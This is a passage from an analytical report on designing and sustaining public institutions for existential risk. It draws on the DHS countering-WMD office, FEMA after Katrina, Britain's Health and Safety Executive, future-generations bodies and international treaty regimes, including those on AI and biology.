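The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then examined the plan in *Homeland Security* (2016). GAO found that the department had eight goals for the first two years and wanted to give outsiders a clearer point of contact. But officials had not fully assessed the problems a merger might create, compared its costs with its benefits, or consulted widely outside the department. GAO recommended that they do all three. The officials refused, arguing that this would duplicate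 earlier work and might disrupt their deliberations.

The department created the office in 2017, and Congress authorized it by law in December 2018. The office absorbed the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and the Office of Health Affairs, among others. Managers followed GAO's advice on carrying out a merger. They appointed a leadership team, created at least 17 working groups and required every employee to join one, so it is hard to blame the later trouble on a failure to involve the staff.

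Morale was very low. According to FEDweek, the office came last among more than 400 parts of federal agencies in a 2019 ranking of places to work, and eighth from the bottom in 2020. Its managers looked into the causes and found that one was the different cultures of the merged offices.

GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021) described weaknesses across the office's work:

| Field | What GAO found |
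|---|---|
| Biological | Trouble since 2009 in defining the mission of two surveillance efforts and in buying suitable technology |
| Nuclear and radiological | Changes to a detection programme for cities that were not based on threats or on the cities' needs |
| Chemical | Programmes across the department still not fully integrated in 2018; a strategy to integrate them still unfinished in July 2021 |

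The department had not yet fully carried out ten of GAO's 16 recommendations. Some of the problems predated the office, so the merger can't have caused them. The chemical finding is more damaging, because the merger was meant to integrate scattered programmes.

The office also struggled as a point of contact. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports that state and local partners wanted more communication and regular meetings covering all the threats. Another GAO report that year found that the replacement radiation monitors the office was buying for Customs and Border Protection would arrive late and might not meet users' needs.

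These weaknesses don't look much like the drift Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. If staff had moved from invisible to visible work, one field should have prospered while another declined, but GAO found problems in every field.

Politics provides another explanation, because the office worked under conditions in which few organisations would do well, merged or not. While it was still new, the leaders of two congressional committees wrote to the department about a newspaper report that it had quietly cut back or dismantled several programmes, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*. By 2021 some lawmakers wanted to move parts of the office elsewhere, as Bloomberg Government's *Low Morale at DHS Weapons Division Flagged for House Lawmakers* notes. The office's legal authority expired in December 2023. Federal News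 Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back amid low morale numbers* reports that about two dozen people, a tenth of the staff, left over six months.

The department made some progress before the end. By March 2024 it had carried out nine of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2018, and five of the other nine were new that month.

Congress dispersed the office in the 2026 budget. The official explanation of the House's January version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, sets out where the money would go:

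| Recipient within Homeland Security | Main work received | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Training, nuclear detection in cities, biological support | 216.7 |
| Secretary's office | Risk assessment, detection planning, biosurveillance centre | 57.2 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research and forensics | 54.4 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors and detectors | 42.1 |
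| Coast Guard, Secret Service and airport security | Portable and handheld detectors | 4.6 |

The final sums may differ because the bill changed before Congress passed it. For instance, the enacted version left out money for immigration enforcement (Painter, 2026, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*). The dispersal still went ahead, and Legis1 calls it the one major concession the Trump administration won from Congress in the act. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reported in May that the office no longer existed.

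Coyle thinks some of the moves make sense, such as giving the radiation monitors to the border agency that uses them. But an assistant secretary used to lead the office, and now a lower-ranking civil servant coordinates its work from the secretary's office. Coyle expects this change to reduce the work's influence considerably. The reorganization also splits the biological work among FEMA, the secretary's office and the research directorate, so a warning about a pathogen may again have to cross several organizational boundaries.

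GAO's objection to the merger also applies to the dispersal, because the congressional explanation does not compare costs and benefits. It requires the secretary to brief Congress on how to ensure "no degradation" of the office's functions, but only after the law takes effect, within 90 days. If the new arrangement also disappoints, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or its reversal did more harm.

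### Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

The department that ran this office was created by a far larger merger in 2003, when the United States combined 22 agencies with more than 170,000 employees in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. One was FEMA, which had been independent and whose director had sat in President Clinton's cabinet. It now belonged to a department concerned mainly with terrorism. Twelve of the 15 disaster scenarios that the department drew up for planning were attacks.

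This fits the theory better than the weapons office does. After 2001, preparing for terrorism earned far more political credit than preparing for hurricanes, though it was no easier to measure. In 2005 the department decided to move FEMA's preparedness work to a separate directorate, leaving FEMA mainly with response and recovery.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast that August, flooding New Orleans and killing well over a thousand people. Federal help was slow and disorganised. The House inquiry, *A Failure of Initiative*, found failures at every level of government. The Senate inquiry reported that more than 15% of FEMA's posts had been vacant for over a year before the storm. Michael Brown, who had led FEMA, blamed the department for taking the agency's money and influence, but investigators also criticised his leadership.

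FEMA's failures are hard to blame entirely on the merger, because the agency also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. It improved later in the decade under a more experienced director.

The Coast Guard is a more useful comparison for FEMA because both joined Homeland Security in the same merger. The Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina and won wide praise. The 2002 law that created the department required it to keep the Coast Guard intact, preserve its ability to carry out all its missions and have its head report directly to the secretary. FEMA had much weaker protection. But the Coast Guard also had its own boats, helicopters and crews, while FEMA mostly coordinated other people's, so legal protection can't explain the whole difference in how they performed.

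The Senate inquiry wanted to replace FEMA with a stronger agency that would stay inside the department and handle both preparedness and response. Congress kept FEMA but adopted much of this approach in 2006. It returned most preparedness work to FEMA, gave the agency's head direct access to the president and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions. Legislators had seen the merger's effects and chose to protect FEMA within the department rather than undo the merger.

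### A merger that worked

Britain's Health and Safety Executive is widely regarded as a success. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens complained that too many laws and separate inspectorates covered safety at work. The executive began work in 1975 and brought together the inspectors of factories, mines, explosives and nuclear sites. Accidents at work killed 651 employees in 1974, compared with fewer than 150 workers a year in the early 2020s. Part of the fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry. An independent review in 2014 found strong support for keeping the executive.

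These inspectors dealt with very different hazards, much as staff at a body for existential risk would, but they all did the same kind of job: making employers control dangers to people. They could share legal powers and methods of investigation, and they could all measure their success by whether deaths and injuries fell.

In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The Department of Energy was then responsible for both oil production and offshore safety. After a public inquiry, ministers moved offshore safety to the executive in 1991. As the theory recommends, they separated the neglected task, safety, from the easily measured one, production, and put it with people who did similar work.

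The government eventually moved nuclear inspectors out of the executive and into a separate organisation, partly because the executive had found it hard to recruit and pay enough specialists. The new organisation became fully independent in 2014. A body that absorbed AI testers would probably have the same difficulty recruiting and paying specialists.

### Which tasks could share a body

The British case suggests combining people who do similar work, even on different hazards. An existential risk agency could reasonably bring together everyone who plans for food shortages, whatever the cause. Combining these planners with AI testers would save much less, because their skills hardly overlap and the two groups would compete for money.

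None of these mergers properly tested whether one body can prevent a global catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the American weapons office made a large attack less likely, because such attacks are so rare that there would probably have been none even without it. GAO could assess the office's programmes, purchases and morale, but not how much it reduced the risk. An existential risk body would have the same trouble proving its worth, and its staff might concentrate on whatever auditors could check.

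Better tests would help, such as the mock orders planned for DNA suppliers. Officials could also plant a realistic warning and time how long it took to reach every agency that needed it. In the invented example, if such tests raised the credit for invisible work from a fifth of its value to half, the agency would choose an 80–20 split. Its work would then be worth 134, which recovers about two-thirds of the loss without a protected budget.

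The American and British cases also provide little evidence about a small central unit, such as a chief risk officer's, which would not merge any agencies and so would avoid most of the culture clash that troubled the weapons office. A full merger would take a long time to settle. The weapons office still had serious morale problems five years after its creation, and AI developers would release many new models in that time.

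## Secrecy, accountability and staying in existence

A body for existential risk would have even less to show for good work than the American weapons office did. Suppose it halved the yearly chance of a global catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without one would rise from about 90% to 95%. A voter who was at first 50% confident that the body was achieving this, rather than nothing, should be only about 51% confident after ten years without a catastrophe. A finance minister looking for savings could say that those years showed the threat had never been serious.

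Many of the people who stand to benefit from the body can't defend it because they don't exist yet. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, note that these people have no voice in politics. Someone else has to speak for them, and nobody can check whether that person represents their wishes correctly. The body would also have to keep some findings secret, so living voters could judge only part of its work.

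### Who decides which risks are worth taking

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk, think the field has a serious accountability problem. They released their critique, *Democratising Risk*, in 2021 and revised it for Beard and Hobson's anthology (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). It argues that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it.

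Cremer and Kemp argue that, under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. They doubt that many people would agree, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Later definitions refer more vaguely to humanity's "potential", which they think is worse in one respect, because readers can no longer see whose values the definition reflects.

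Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of treating new technology as inevitable. Scholars who believe nobody can stop a dangerous technology will recommend building a safer version first, and will seldom ask whether to build it at all. Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification as evidence that governments can hold a technology back.

Much of the philosophical criticism does not apply to a remit like the one in American law, which defines existential risk as human extinction, without reference to humanity's potential. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more does not depend on counting future people. Testers can now examine highly capable models, so Cremer and Kemp's complaint that researchers favour AI because it leaves the most room for speculation is out of date.

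Their warning about small groups of experts is harder to dismiss. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from people who made fortunes in technology. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, whose founders include a co-founder of Facebook, had given $196 million in grants related to risks from AI. Cremer and Kemp point out that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published *Future Proof*, has passed advice from prominent scholars in the field to the British government. A new public body would probably recruit from the same circle. Even honest and very able staff could share assumptions that none of them had questioned.

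### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp also worry about a "Stomp Reflex", in which frightened leaders respond to a crisis by using emergency powers to reassert their authority and moving decisions out of public view. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of nuclear war left the US president able to order a nuclear attack alone. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, since badly run governments may both rely on them and lose more lives, but the finding is a reason to doubt that they help.

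Once ministers describe a problem as a threat to national security, it tends to move from ordinary politics to military and intelligence officials, whom voters did not choose and few outsiders can question. This process, called securitisation, has some advantages, since funding arrives quickly and these officials can keep secrets. American oversight of frontier AI has already moved partly in this direction, with classified tests and an unpublished framework for releasing models. Because no threat sounds worse than extinction, a body for existential risk would be especially prone to securitisation.

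In a paper on technologies that could let small groups destroy civilisation, Bostrom considered the extreme measure of making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones. He was asking what it would take to survive if such a technology appeared, not proposing the tags for today. Cremer and Kemp reply that an aspiring autocrat would find the argument useful anyway.

As remedies, they want scholars to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, to state their moral and factual assumptions, and to learn from climate science and disaster research. They also want the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs. Above all, they want ordinary citizens to deliberate on its policy recommendations and approve them before governments act. They expect citizens to reject, for example, any plan to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement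 in humanity's distant prospects.

They also think democratic decisions would be more accurate, citing a mathematical model in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a group of individually stronger but similar ones. However, the model assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and recognises a better answer when they see it, and neither may be true of voters arguing about a lockdown. The historical evidence is more persuasive, since democracies have been good at preventing famines.

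Cremer and Kemp prefer bans and moratoria to surveillance, but a government can't enforce a ban without watching for violations. Monitoring is manageable if the banned activity needs a huge data centre, because inspectors can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. Enforcing a ban would be much harder with a pathogen that someone could make in a garage.

### The case for insulating experts

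Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible. One vote hardly ever changes an election, so voters have little reason to study a subject as complicated as AI, or even to think carefully about what they already know. Politicians who want to be re-elected favour benefits that voters will notice soon. Other forms of government may have worse flaws, but Porter and Gibbons think these ones give us reason to hesitate before relying on democracy in every case.

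They argue only that justice may permit experiments with some non-democratic systems, and don't claim to know which system would do better. That is a large step to base on a doubt. They acknowledge that most of today's non-democracies would also have been terribly unprepared for a much deadlier Covid-19.

Boyd and Wilson want work on extreme risks kept apart from day-to-day politics. A democracy can insulate experts in this way and still hold elections, and central banks are the usual model. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet an inflation target set by ministers, and the public can check its performance against monthly inflation figures. No comparable figure exists for the risk of extinction, so an independent body could perform badly for decades without anyone noticing. It makes more sense to protect the experts' freedom to investigate and speak, and to leave decisions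 that restrict people's freedom to politicians whom voters can remove.

### Overseeing work that is dangerous to publish

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, such as a method for making a virus more contagious. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on a bird flu virus that scientists had adapted to spread between mammals. The board backed publication of revised versions the following March. By then it was clear that it would be hard to get the missing details to every scientist who needed them while keeping them from everyone else.

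Officials have a reason to keep too much secret, because they may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but will probably face no consequences for withholding something harmless. Secrecy also hides mistakes. After the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019, a journalist's request led New Zealand's government to release part of the terrorism entry from its secret risk register. Boyd and Wilson report that the entry rated the threat "very high" after the attacks, but they could not tell what the earlier rating had been, which the public needed to know to judge whether officials had missed the danger.

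Boyd and Wilson accept some redactions, for instance to avoid revealing a security weakness or damaging foreign relations, but want openness to be the default. Officials can often publish a problem without the details an attacker would use. If 18 out of 100 DNA suppliers filled a mock order for a dangerous sequence, the body could publish the number and the date of the next test, but withhold the suppliers' names until they had fixed the fault. Redaction works badly when the report criticises the officials who decide what to redact.

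A parliamentary committee whose members may see secret material can check what officials have removed. In 2012 the US Senate's intelligence committee finished a report of more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's treatment of prisoners. The committee exposed serious abuses, but only after a long fight with the agency. The public waited two years for a redacted summary of about 500 pages, and in that time CIA employees improperly searched computers the committee's staff were using. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2025 that the Cabinet Office had too much control over the committee's staff. The Cabinet Office also leads on catastrophic emergencies, so a committee overseeing that work would need staff of its own.

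Members of parliament can rarely judge whether a vaccine plan would work. A red team, a group of independent experts who look for ways to make a plan fail, can judge this for them. Boyd and Wilson think a red team might have exposed the weaknesses in New Zealand's pandemic plans. But a team hired by the body may avoid embarrassing it, so it would be better for the team to report to the committee.

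Citizens' assemblies suit questions of values, which experts have no special authority to answer. Officials choose the members by lottery to resemble the wider population, and the members hear evidence before making recommendations. An assembly could spend several weekends deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for faster medical research, but it couldn't read classified test results and would be far too slow for an emergency. *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), a discussion paper for the Welsh parliament by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, cites a survey in which 77% of Senedd members were open to working with such groups, compared with 64% of MPs in London.

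### Whether long-term bodies last

A body for existential risk may have to work for decades before anyone needs it, and many bodies with long-term missions have not lasted that long. The table covers six of the best known. Most of the details for Israel, Hungary, Finland and Wales come from Rose and Hoffmann (2026) in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, an atlas of such institutions.

| Body | Dates | Powers | Fate |
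|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Review bills, propose laws, demand documents; could in effect delay a bill | Post left vacant, then formally abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | 2008–2011 as an independent office | Investigate complaints, suspend some harmful administrative measures, ask courts to review laws | Lost independence; now a deputy to another commissioner |
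| New Zealand's Commission for the Future | 1977–1982 | Study, publish, report to a minister | Abolished by the government that created it |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | Research for Congress | Congress cut off its funding |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993; permanent since 2000 | Respond to the government's report on the future; assess technology | Still running |
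| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Since 2016 | Review public bodies, which must follow recommendations or explain why not | Still running |

The Israeli commissioner, a former judge called Shlomo Shoham, was an adviser with at most four staff, but he could hold up urgent legislation because he decided how long he needed to assess a bill. He avoided using this power aggressively, though he once informally threatened a delay to speed up a law bringing disabled children into ordinary schools. Of the 166 legislative initiatives his office launched, 93 succeeded. Members of parliament came to resent the office's cost and authority. One, quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), complained that the commission did not separate giving facts from deciding "what is good and what is bad".

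Hungary's ombudsman had about 35 staff and much stronger legal protection. Parliament had created the post almost unanimously, and removing the ombudsman took a two-thirds majority. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats and used that majority to rewrite the constitution. The ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, had also come into conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government, and he resigned in 2012.

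Six cases are too few to show that long-term bodies survive by being harmless. The two survivors, Finland's committee and the Welsh commissioner, can't block or delay anything. The Finnish committee consists of 17 members of parliament who mostly study and discuss, and Jones and colleagues think it has had enough power to matter but too little to provoke a major challenge. But the New Zealand commission and the American office also had only advisory powers, and neither still exists. If two of the six bodies had survived by chance, regardless of their power, there would be a 40% probability that both came from the four without power to block or delay.

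The surviving institutions also have a regular role in the work of other public bodies. Every Finnish government must send parliament a report on the future, which requires a response. In Wales, 56 public bodies must set long-term objectives, which the commissioner reviews. Abolishing either institution would therefore disrupt a routine that many officials know. This may explain their survival better than their weakness does, though the Israeli commissioner had a regular role in legislation and his office did not survive.

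National politics also affects whether such institutions survive. Finland has a tradition of consensus, and Labour led every Welsh government until May 2026. The Welsh Conservatives (2026) promised in their manifesto to abolish the commissioner's office, but won only seven of the 96 seats (Owens, *What Wales’s new political landscape means for cycling*). Plaid Cymru now leads the government, and the commissioner, Derek Walker, was still in the post in late May. The office has existed for only a few months under a government that Labour doesn't lead.

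Survival is also a poor measure of success. Malta has had a Guardian of Future Generations since 2012, but all its members resigned in 2015 because they had too few resources, and its budget today is just €70,000. Rose and Hoffmann describe the Finnish committee's influence on particular decisions as indirect and rather weak. The Welsh auditor general found that the law behind the commissioner had changed how public bodies talk and plan, but was not producing the "system-wide change" its drafters intended. Shoham may have achieved more in five years than some of these bodies will in twenty, but five years of good work is not enough for existential risk, because the danger continues afterwards.

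None of these cases tests the remit directly. Jones and colleagues found that only one of the institutions they studied had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risk. The others dealt with pensions, pollution and planning, where people can see some results within a few years.

### How to close an office without repealing its law

Governments can get rid of a body without voting to abolish it. Israel didn't appoint a second commissioner, although the law required one. In New Zealand, The Press' *Commission will continue to function* (1982) reported in April that both women who directed the Commission for the Future were leaving the next month, but that only an act of parliament could abolish it. The government abolished it later that year. In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress removed funding for the American office, which had about 150 staff and $22 million a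 year.

A fixed term helps only if someone fills the post afterwards. Wales appoints its commissioner for seven years and Hungary chose six, so that the holder would outlast the parliament that made the appointment. A founding law could also keep the incumbent in post until a successor starts, or have a deputy take over automatically. Either rule would have kept the Israeli office open after 2006, at least until parliament voted openly to close it.

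The body's funding needs similar protection. In Britain a parliamentary commission, rather than the Treasury, examines the budget of the National Audit Office, which audits the government. A risk body could have the same arrangement, with funding settled for five years at a time. This would prevent a minister whom the body had criticised from quietly cutting its budget, though Parliament could still cut it.

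Putting the work inside a larger institution also protects it, although some of the work may disappear. The House Science Committee credits the Office of Technology Assessment with 700 reports in about 20 years. Congress later gave the task to its auditor, GAO, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). GAO then announced plans to expand its team from 49 analysts to 140. But the larger institution can also face cuts. A 2025 House proposal would have cut GAO's budget by about half, and Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reports that officials feared losing technology assessment altogether. That May, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reports.

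Requiring ministers to reply to recommendations is the least burdensome safeguard. In Hungary, recipients of the ombudsman's recommendations had 30 days to respond. In Wales, a public body that rejects the commissioner's advice must give its reasons, and the responses are public. The Welsh Government (2026) answered 46 recommendations from a single report in this way. Ministers can still reject a recommendation, but they can't claim they were unaware of it. If a finding is secret, they could send their reply to the cleared committee instead of publishing it.

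### Capture by industry and the security services

A body that lasts may end up serving the companies it is supposed to check, even if nobody is bribed. Officials may hope for a job with an AI developer, or may depend on developers for access to their models, as the British biosecurity lab will depend on them for computing. Israel and Hungary barred recent politicians from the post, and a law on existential risk could apply similar rules to industry. A total ban on former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. A more sensible rule would make them sell their shares, keep them out of decisions about their old employer, and make them wait a year or two before returning to the industry.

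Security services would capture the body mainly by controlling information. They hold the secrets it needs and often decide who may see them, so they could delay staff clearances if its director criticised them. The Israeli commissioner could demand documents from ministries, except those on foreign relations that bore on national security. A body for existential risk with the same restriction could hardly examine nuclear war or biological weapons. The law that sets it up should give it a right to such documents and let it appeal to a judge or the cleared committee if an agency refuses.

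The law should also make secrecy and emergency powers expire unless someone justifies renewing them. Expiry dates alone are a weak check, though. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until 2020. Renewal would be a stricter test if the cleared committee first had to report on how officials had used the powers and whether the powers had worked.

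No legal safeguard can stop a government with a majority as large as Orbán's from abolishing the body. In most democracies, though, governments have smaller majorities and worry about bad publicity. A well-drafted law can at least force them to argue for abolition in public, while the body still has a director and staff to answer them.

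## Grouping the risks at international level

Even a well-designed national body has little control over what happens abroad. A virus that escaped from a foreign laboratory could arrive by plane within a day, and people anywhere can download an open-weight AI model released in another country.

Each country also has a reason to leave prevention to the others. Suppose 20 countries study dangerous viruses, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic that would cost each of the 20 $500 billion. A country can remove its own risk of starting one for $1 billion a year.

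| Who pays for safety | Yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected yearly cost, including safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.98% | $9.9 billion per country |
| One country | 1.88% | $10.4 billion for that country, $9.4 billion for each of the others |
| All 20 | 0% | $1 billion per country |

A country that pays alone loses about half a billion dollars a year, although it saves the others more than $9 billion between them. All 20 countries would be much better off if they all paid, but a finance ministry that counts only its own country's losses will refuse to pay first.

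Asteroids are easier because one country's telescopes and spacecraft can protect everybody and NASA has been willing to pay. A large, rich country may also find other kinds of prevention worthwhile for its own benefit alone, as Shulman and Thornley calculated for the United States, but it can't inspect a foreign laboratory without permission.

### What the treaties cover

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, mapped the international arrangements for eight hazards and two underlying problems, inequality and ecological collapse. They did the mapping in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with global risks. As well as treaties and UN agencies, they included networks of scientists, campaign groups and companies, because these do most of the governing for some hazards.

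| Hazard | What existed in 2019 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties to prevent it | Little preparation for the aftermath |
| Climate change | UN treaties, a scientific panel and funds | No plan for tipping points or extreme warming |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Health agencies and two weapons bans | No inspections for biological weapons; weak national health systems |
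| Asteroids | Shared tracking, warnings and deflection research | Little preparation for an impact |
| Supervolcanoes | Networks of observatories and scientists | No global organisation in charge; no standard alert levels |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | Non-binding decisions against large-scale use | Almost no binding rules |
| AI | Voluntary principles, safety research, talks on autonomous weapons | No international law on developing highly capable AI |
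| Unknown risks | Scattered attempts to spot new threats | No established way to combine them |

The number of treaties is a poor measure of how well they work. Rhodes and Kemp cite a database of 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements, yet they found no overall framework for fresh water or nitrogen pollution. Staffing and funding also bear little relation to danger. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban had about 500 staff and €70 million a year. The biological weapons ban had three staff and no inspectors, although pathogens, unlike nerve agents, can spread around the world.

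Nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes share a gap in governance. Once prevention has failed, governments rely on general disaster arrangements, which Rhodes and Kemp doubt could cope with a global catastrophe. International planning for years without harvests would help with all three. This shared need is a better reason for a joint international remit than the number of separate treaties.

The most successful regime on the map is narrow. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stay out, which directly counters the temptation to leave the work to others. In the invented example, a country that stayed out after the other 19 had joined would save half a billion dollars a year, so joining would be worthwhile if staying out meant losing more than that in trade.

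Rhodes and Kemp complain that no central body has the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them, but they don't propose one with powers over every hazard. They want the UN to get better at foresight, and think a coordinating body could be useful if work on one risk makes another worse. Their own map gives reason for caution about coordinators, since the UN Environment Programme is supposed to coordinate the UN's environmental treaties but has struggled to do so with too few resources.

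They also suggest "tail risk treaties", under which governments would agree in advance to act much faster if early warning signs appeared. A government might accept a demanding duty more readily while it seems unlikely to apply. Governments would find it hard to agree on which signs should count, and later on whether those signs had appeared, because some would have a strong interest in denying it.

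### AI and biology since 2019

There are now many more international efforts on AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature, but it mainly protects human rights and democracy and does not require members to apply it to national security. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration organised by France, lists several other efforts to build on, including voluntary commitments from a summit in Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. None of these gives an international body the power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

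Governments have made more legal progress on pandemics. They amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, adding a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement, but put off opening it for signature until they had settled how to share pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which limits the effect of the new rules in a country with many of the world's leading laboratories.

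The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it using an AI verification system. Such a system would need experts in both AI and biology, which the convention's tiny secretariat could hardly provide. UNESCO's ethics recommendations cover both fields but are not binding.

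### Grouping hazards by how they escalate

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, have tried a different way of grouping the risks. They had already compiled a list of 302 hazards, from floods to cyberattacks. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) used 254 responses from experts on which of these hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe.

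Stauffer and colleagues picked the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most. All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while answers about flash floods split 38 to 39. The ten also include deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons, volcanic gases, antimicrobial resistance, infrastructure failures and harmful algal blooms. Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing from the original list, and the researchers added both as processes that could make many other hazards worse.

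A weakness of the method is that it measures agreement among whoever chose to answer, and a hazard needed only five responses to qualify. A hazard that all five respondents feared would therefore rank above one that 90 out of 100 experts feared. This may be why the ten include algal blooms but not asteroids. Stauffer and colleagues don't present the list as complete, and it would make a poor legal definition of a remit.

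Their account of what the hazards have in common is more useful. Such hazards tend to reinforce themselves, cross borders, trigger other failures and overwhelm responders. In the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, the WHO and the affected countries were slow to react, and more than 11,000 people died. Governments could look for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing, whatever its cause. For example, they could agree in advance not to ban food exports, since panicked bans could turn one region's failed harvest into a famine elsewhere.

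Stauffer and colleagues think the central parts of governments, rather than disaster agencies, should probably handle risks on this scale. Britain, where the Cabinet Office leads in a catastrophe, is closer to this than the United States, which gives much of the work to FEMA. They also argue that no single institution has the legitimacy to act independently globally.

So far the visible results have mostly been more discussion. UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* included online sessions on what the findings meant for research and governance. An earlier study for the same office, by the Simon Institute in Geneva, did more to get existential risk into official documents. It set out 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology, and a 2023 review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's plan for reducing disaster risk, cited it several times. The framework expires in 2030, so negotiations on a successor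 would be a natural time to ask governments to plan for global catastrophes as well as ordinary disasters.

### Whether to centralise

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international bodies to ask whether the world needs a single body for AI. They compared one body with many on six points.

| Consideration | Does it favour one body? | Historical case |
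|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Cost and participation | Yes | Hundreds of environmental agreements make it expensive for poorer countries to take part |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | In 1947, 19 countries negotiated tariff cuts in 8 months; the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months |
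| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping: taking an issue to the most favourable organisation | It depends | Rich countries moved intellectual property to bodies that suited them; campaigners left stalled talks and won a landmine ban |
| Coordination | It depends | Many trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but this took decades |

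One of their cases is particularly relevant to a joint remit. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments eventually amended the treaty to phase these down too. A body responsible for both ozone depletion and climate change might have acted sooner.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that one well-designed, adaptable body for a coherent set of AI issues could help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than many separate bodies, because it might block better attempts. They recommended first monitoring the existing bodies to see whether their rules conflicted, whether they worked together, and whether anyone was filling the gaps. Luke Kemp, one of Cihon's co-authors, also co-wrote the map of treaties, so the two studies' shared caution about centralising shouldn't count as two independent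 opinions.

Their objections apply even more strongly to a single body for every existential risk, because its subjects would be far less coherent. Suppose a treaty had five parts, and a major power had an 80% chance of accepting each one separately. If these chances were independent and the power had to accept all five or none, it would have only about a 33% chance of joining.

Package deals can also make agreement easier by letting countries trade concessions. In the negotiations that created the WTO, many poorer countries accepted stricter rules on intellectual property partly to get better market access for their textiles and farm goods. A treaty on AI and biology could similarly offer vaccines and computing power to countries that accepted inspections.

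### A panel, a platform, a treaty or separate regimes

An expert panel on global catastrophic risks would be the easiest of these to set up. It could work like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science but can't tell governments what to do. A panel that covered all the risks could study how they interact, which separate panels tend to miss. But even advisory panels can meet resistance. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States blocked it at the G7. The climate panel takes several years to complete each full assessment, and a report on AI that took that long would be badly out of date when it was published.

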